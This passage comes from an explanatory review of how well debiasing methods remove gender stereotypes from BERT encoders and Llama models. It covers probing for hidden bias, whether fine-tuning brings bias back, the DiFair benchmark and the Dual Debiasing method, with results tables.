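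They tested the idea by training a linear probe to separate male from female words, using only words with a definite gender, such as "actress" and "king". They then applied it to words such as "nurse" and "mechanic", taken from sentences without any gendered words. If the vectors contained no stereotypes, the probe's predictions should match the stereotype about half the time. The table gives the results for the larger BERT.

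| Version | SEAT | Pronoun score | Probe accuracy on stereotyped words | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Context-Debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| Sent-Debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |

The pronoun score uses templates such as "___ is a doctor". For each gendered word w and occupation x, it takes

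ln [ p(w | x) / p(w) ]

where p(w) is the probability of w without the occupation, and then compares the values for "he" and "she". Confidence is the average distance of the probe's probabilities from one half, so its maximum is 0.5.

Context-Debias greatly improved the SEAT result but worsened the pronoun score. Sent-Debias greatly improved the pronoun score but left the SEAT result unchanged. Counterfactual augmentation improved both. The probe found most of the stereotypes after Sent-Debias and augmentation. Sent-Debias is the clearest case of hidden bias, because the probe's confidence fell almost to zero while its accuracy hardly changed.

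Sent-Debias may do so well on the pronoun score because the model is predicting the gendered word, as it does in Meade and colleagues' version of CrowS-Pairs. But this can be only part of the explanation, because Sent-Debias still had the lowest score when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and had the model predict the occupation from the gendered word.

The probe used only about 50 stereotyped words, so the difference between 78% and 75% is only one or two words. More of the words were male than female, so a probe that always predicted "male" would be right about 59% of the time if every word counted equally. The 62% for Context-Debias may therefore mean that little stereotype information was left. The case for hidden bias is much stronger for Sent-Debias, because the probe's accuracy with ALBERT was 83% before debiasing and 82% after.

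Later work on where encoders store gender helps explain why it is so hard to remove. In the Dutch BERT that Klein and colleagues trained, the most informative of the 768 dimensions was enough to tell male from female words with 77% accuracy. Removing that dimension made almost no difference to a classifier that used all the others, whose accuracy stayed above 92%. A method that removes only a few directions could therefore leave plenty of gender information behind. The Dutch model learned from only 26 million words, far fewer than the English BERT, but it had the same number of dimensions.

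Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured gender information layer by layer. Their method treats a probe as a way of compressing data. Sending someone a list of people's genders takes one bit per person. If the receiver has the encoder's vector for each person's biography, and a classifier trained on the part of the list already received, the sender needs fewer bits for the rest. A compression of 10 means the message is a tenth as long. Compression is high when a classifier can learn gender from a few examples, so it depends less on the details of the probe than plain accuracy does.

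In every encoder tested, gender information decreased through the earlier layers and then rose to its highest level in the last one, which supplies the vectors that people use. Debiasing usually changed this pattern little. For the larger BERT, compression in the last layer was 23.1 originally, 20.3 after further training on gender-swapped text, and 12.0 when the model was trained on such text from the start. In BERT-base, extra dropout raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6 even though it improved ICAT on StereoSet from 62.0 to 66.5. A better masked-word score can therefore accompany more gender information in the vectors.

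These figures need careful interpretation because most biographies contain "he" or "she". An encoder that represents the text accurately will therefore record the person's gender, which is not stereotyping. The probe by Tokpo and colleagues is more informative about stereotyping because its test sentences contained no gendered words.

The pattern across layers also appeared in Jina Embeddings, a newer encoder for document search, which suggests that it is not specific to BERT. But Zakizadeh and Pilehvar tested debiasing only on BERT and RoBERTa, and they did not test MABEL or FairFil. It is unknown whether debiasing works better on encoders released since 2024, such as ModernBERT.

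### Does fine-tuning bring the bias back?

Even if debiasing removes stereotypes from the vectors, fine-tuning changes the encoder again. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) compared seven encoders with versions debiased by Context-Debias, counterfactual augmentation and extra dropout, 28 models in all. Each debiasing method lowered bias on the masked-word measures. After fine-tuning, the debiased models generally showed less bias than the originals in judging sentence similarity, but often more in predicting occupations and in natural language inference.

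They also checked whether the masked-word measures predicted which models would be biased in practice. Across three measures and three tasks, the rank correlations ranged from −0.20 to 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only two of the nine were statistically significant. When they measured the masked-word scores after fine-tuning, only one correlation was significant.

Kaneko and colleagues attribute the increase in bias to the tasks' training data. Male words outnumber female ones by 2.5 to 1 in MNLI, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 1.6 to 1 in the sentence-similarity data, and the number of models that became more biased was higher for the more unbalanced datasets. With only three datasets, however, that order would occur by chance one time in six. Labels can also teach stereotypes. If an example says that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking", the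 model will learn that nurses are women.

Bias, measured every 500 steps during fine-tuning, rose in both the original and the debiased models. This is weaker evidence that the bias returned than it seems, because the new classifier starts with random weights and performs about equally badly for everyone, so a bias score should rise as it learns the task. The comparison with the original models is more useful. Some debiased models were more biased than the originals even at the first measurements, which suggests that the debiasing had never helped with those tasks.

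Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning undoes debiasing. Jin and colleagues argued in 2021 that the benefits survive fine-tuning, but Kaneko and colleagues reply that this conclusion rested on one encoder and two datasets. He and colleagues accept that relearning may explain MABEL's small effect on Bias-in-Bios, but they count their other results as support for Jin and colleagues. Kaneko and colleagues did not test MABEL, whose advantage on WinoBias survived fine-tuning on ordinary text. That result is a counterexample to the claim that fine-tuning always undoes debiasing.

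Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's results complicate the idea of relearning. When they fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations, the vectors lost much of their gender information, especially in the last layers. In many cases they ended up with less than the vectors of a network fine-tuned from random weights. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suspect that much of the remaining bias is in the classifier on top of the encoder, though they did not test the classifier separately. Their result is compatible with that of Kaneko and colleagues, because an encoder can lose most of its gender information but keep the part that helps predict occupations, and a classifier trained on data in which most nurses are women will use that part.

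If so, it makes sense to debias the task's own training data. Tokpo and colleagues tried this by adding gender-swapped copies of the training examples, using the larger BERT and biographies from 14 occupations. They swapped the gendered words in the test biographies and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.051 for ordinary BERT, 0.047 for the encoder debiased with counterfactual augmentation, and 0.008 for ordinary BERT trained on the task data with the swapped copies added. Sent-Debias also did well, at 0.007.

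The gap in how often the system recognised men's and women's occupations was harder to reduce. It was 0.135 for ordinary BERT, between 0.132 and 0.140 for the debiased encoders, and 0.122 with swapped task data. Since each figure varied by 0.02 or 0.03 between repetitions, none of these differences is clear. Swapping words stops a system from relying on the words on the list, but men and women in the same occupation may also write about different things.

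### Gender that a sentence requires

Debiasing can also remove information a model needs to understand a sentence. In "The queen lifted [MASK] crown", "queen" makes "her" the right answer, but a model that has been debiased too far may give "his" and "her" equal odds.

Standard benchmarks can miss this loss because few of their examples depend on gender. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) compared results on test data containing female, male and stereotypical words. It found that standard benchmarks underestimated the effect of debiasing on performance in every task. GLUE scores are therefore weaker evidence that debiased encoders still perform well.

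*DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) introduces a masked-word test for both faults. The test has 2,506 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit, each with one gendered word masked. In 984 of them, the rest of the sentence determines the gender. The other 1,522 contain no such clue, so a fair model should not favour either gender. The researchers replaced names and dates with random ones, keeping a name's gender where it mattered, so that a model could not simply recall the original sentence.

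For each sentence, let p(m) be the probability of the most likely male word and p(f) that of the most likely female word. The scores are

S = average of | p(m) − p(f) | over the sentences that determine the gender
N = 1 − average of | p(m) − p(f) | over the neutral sentences
overall = 2 S N / (S + N)

Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 0.85 and "his" 0.05 in the sentence about the queen, so S is 0.8. In "The doctor lifted [MASK] pen", it gives "his" 0.6 and "her" 0.2, so N is 0.6. The overall score is then 0.69. A broken prediction head that gave all these words almost no probability would have an N of nearly 1, but its S and overall score would be close to 0. A broken head is therefore easier to detect with DiFair than with ICAT, which is still 50 for random guessing.

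The next table gives the results for BERT-base as percentages. A person who took the same test scored 93.85 overall.

| Version | Gender required (S) | Neutral (N) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Extra dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Context-Debias | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ADELE | 34.3 | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

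ADELE trains small added modules on gender-swapped text, and Auto-Debias trains the model to give even odds on prompts that bring out its stereotypes. These two methods and counterfactual augmentation all made BERT more neutral, but also much less decisive where the gender was clear. No method improved the overall score by more than half a point.

Zakizadeh and colleagues checked whether the models had become worse at filling blanks in general. After counterfactual augmentation, BERT's top choice was a gendered word of some kind in 71% of the sentences that required one, compared with 80% before. They conclude that the debiased models mostly still find suitable words but are less sure of the gender. For Auto-Debias the figure was 63%, so general damage to the model's ability to fill blanks probably played a larger part there.

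A weakness of S is that it uses the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so a model that gave "his" a high probability for the queen would score as well as one that gave "her" the same probability. One would have to check separately that the model favors the right gender. The mistake is probably rare in ordinary BERT, but it could matter for a debiased model.

Incomplete word lists may explain part of the loss in masked-word prediction from counterfactual augmentation. If "queen" is not on the list, swapping turns "The queen lifted her crown" into "The queen lifted his crown", and training on both versions teaches the model that either pronoun can refer to a queen. Names cause the same problem when the program doesn't swap them.

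MABEL could have this fault, because its short word list does not include "queen" and "king". Zakizadeh and colleagues did not test MABEL, so nobody knows how much factual gender information it lost. Testing it on DiFair would be simple, and if it scored poorly, a longer word list would be an obvious remedy.

An encoder that has not been debiased may also misrepresent factual gender. In Klein and colleagues' Dutch BERT, the vector for a profession matched the person's stated gender far more often when that gender was stereotypical for the profession. A good debiasing method would therefore have to weaken the stereotype and give more weight to the facts in the sentence.

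### Removing the stereotype and keeping the fact

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) try to separate gender stereotypes from factual gender. Their method edits the weights in about a third of a trained model's layers. They find the stereotypes using prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because", with 219 occupations that people associate with one gender. They find factual gender using the same prompts with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". The method then uses LEACE to identify the directions that carry the stereotypes, and removes them except for those much more strongly related to factual gender.

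To measure the result, they take the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" after each prompt, call it y, and fit the line

y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

Here x_s is how strongly people associate the word with men or women, and x_f is its factual gender. Ideally, a_s would fall to zero and a_f would stay high. The table compares Dual Debiasing with a version of the method that doesn't protect factual gender.

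| Model | a_s: original → unprotected / dual | a_f: original → unprotected / dual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 → 0.118 / 0.128 | 0.311 → 0.171 / 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 → 0.098 / 0.119 | 0.322 → 0.159 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 → 0.084 / 0.140 | 0.333 → 0.157 / 0.209 |

Dual Debiasing kept more factual gender than the unprotected method in all three models, but it also kept more of the stereotypes. A gentler version of the unprotected method might do the same, so the ratio of a_f to a_s is a fairer test. By that measure, the protection was clearly worthwhile only for Llama 2 13B, where the ratio rose from 1.62 without it to 1.73 with it. The ratio hardly changed for Llama 2 7B and fell from 1.87 to 1.49 for Llama 3.

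Information about stereotypes and factual gender overlaps, which limits what the method can do. In the layers of Llama 2 13B that Limisiewicz and colleagues edited, the method removed about 99% of the measured link with stereotypes, but also between 54% and 69% of the link with factual gender. They found that factual gender was concentrated in a few strong directions, while stereotypes were spread thinly over hundreds.

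The method was tested only on text generators of the Llama family. BERT's layers contain the type of component it edits, so it could be tried on an encoder. Because the method changes layers before the last one, the prediction head would receive altered vectors, and the LM score would have to be measured again along with DiFair.
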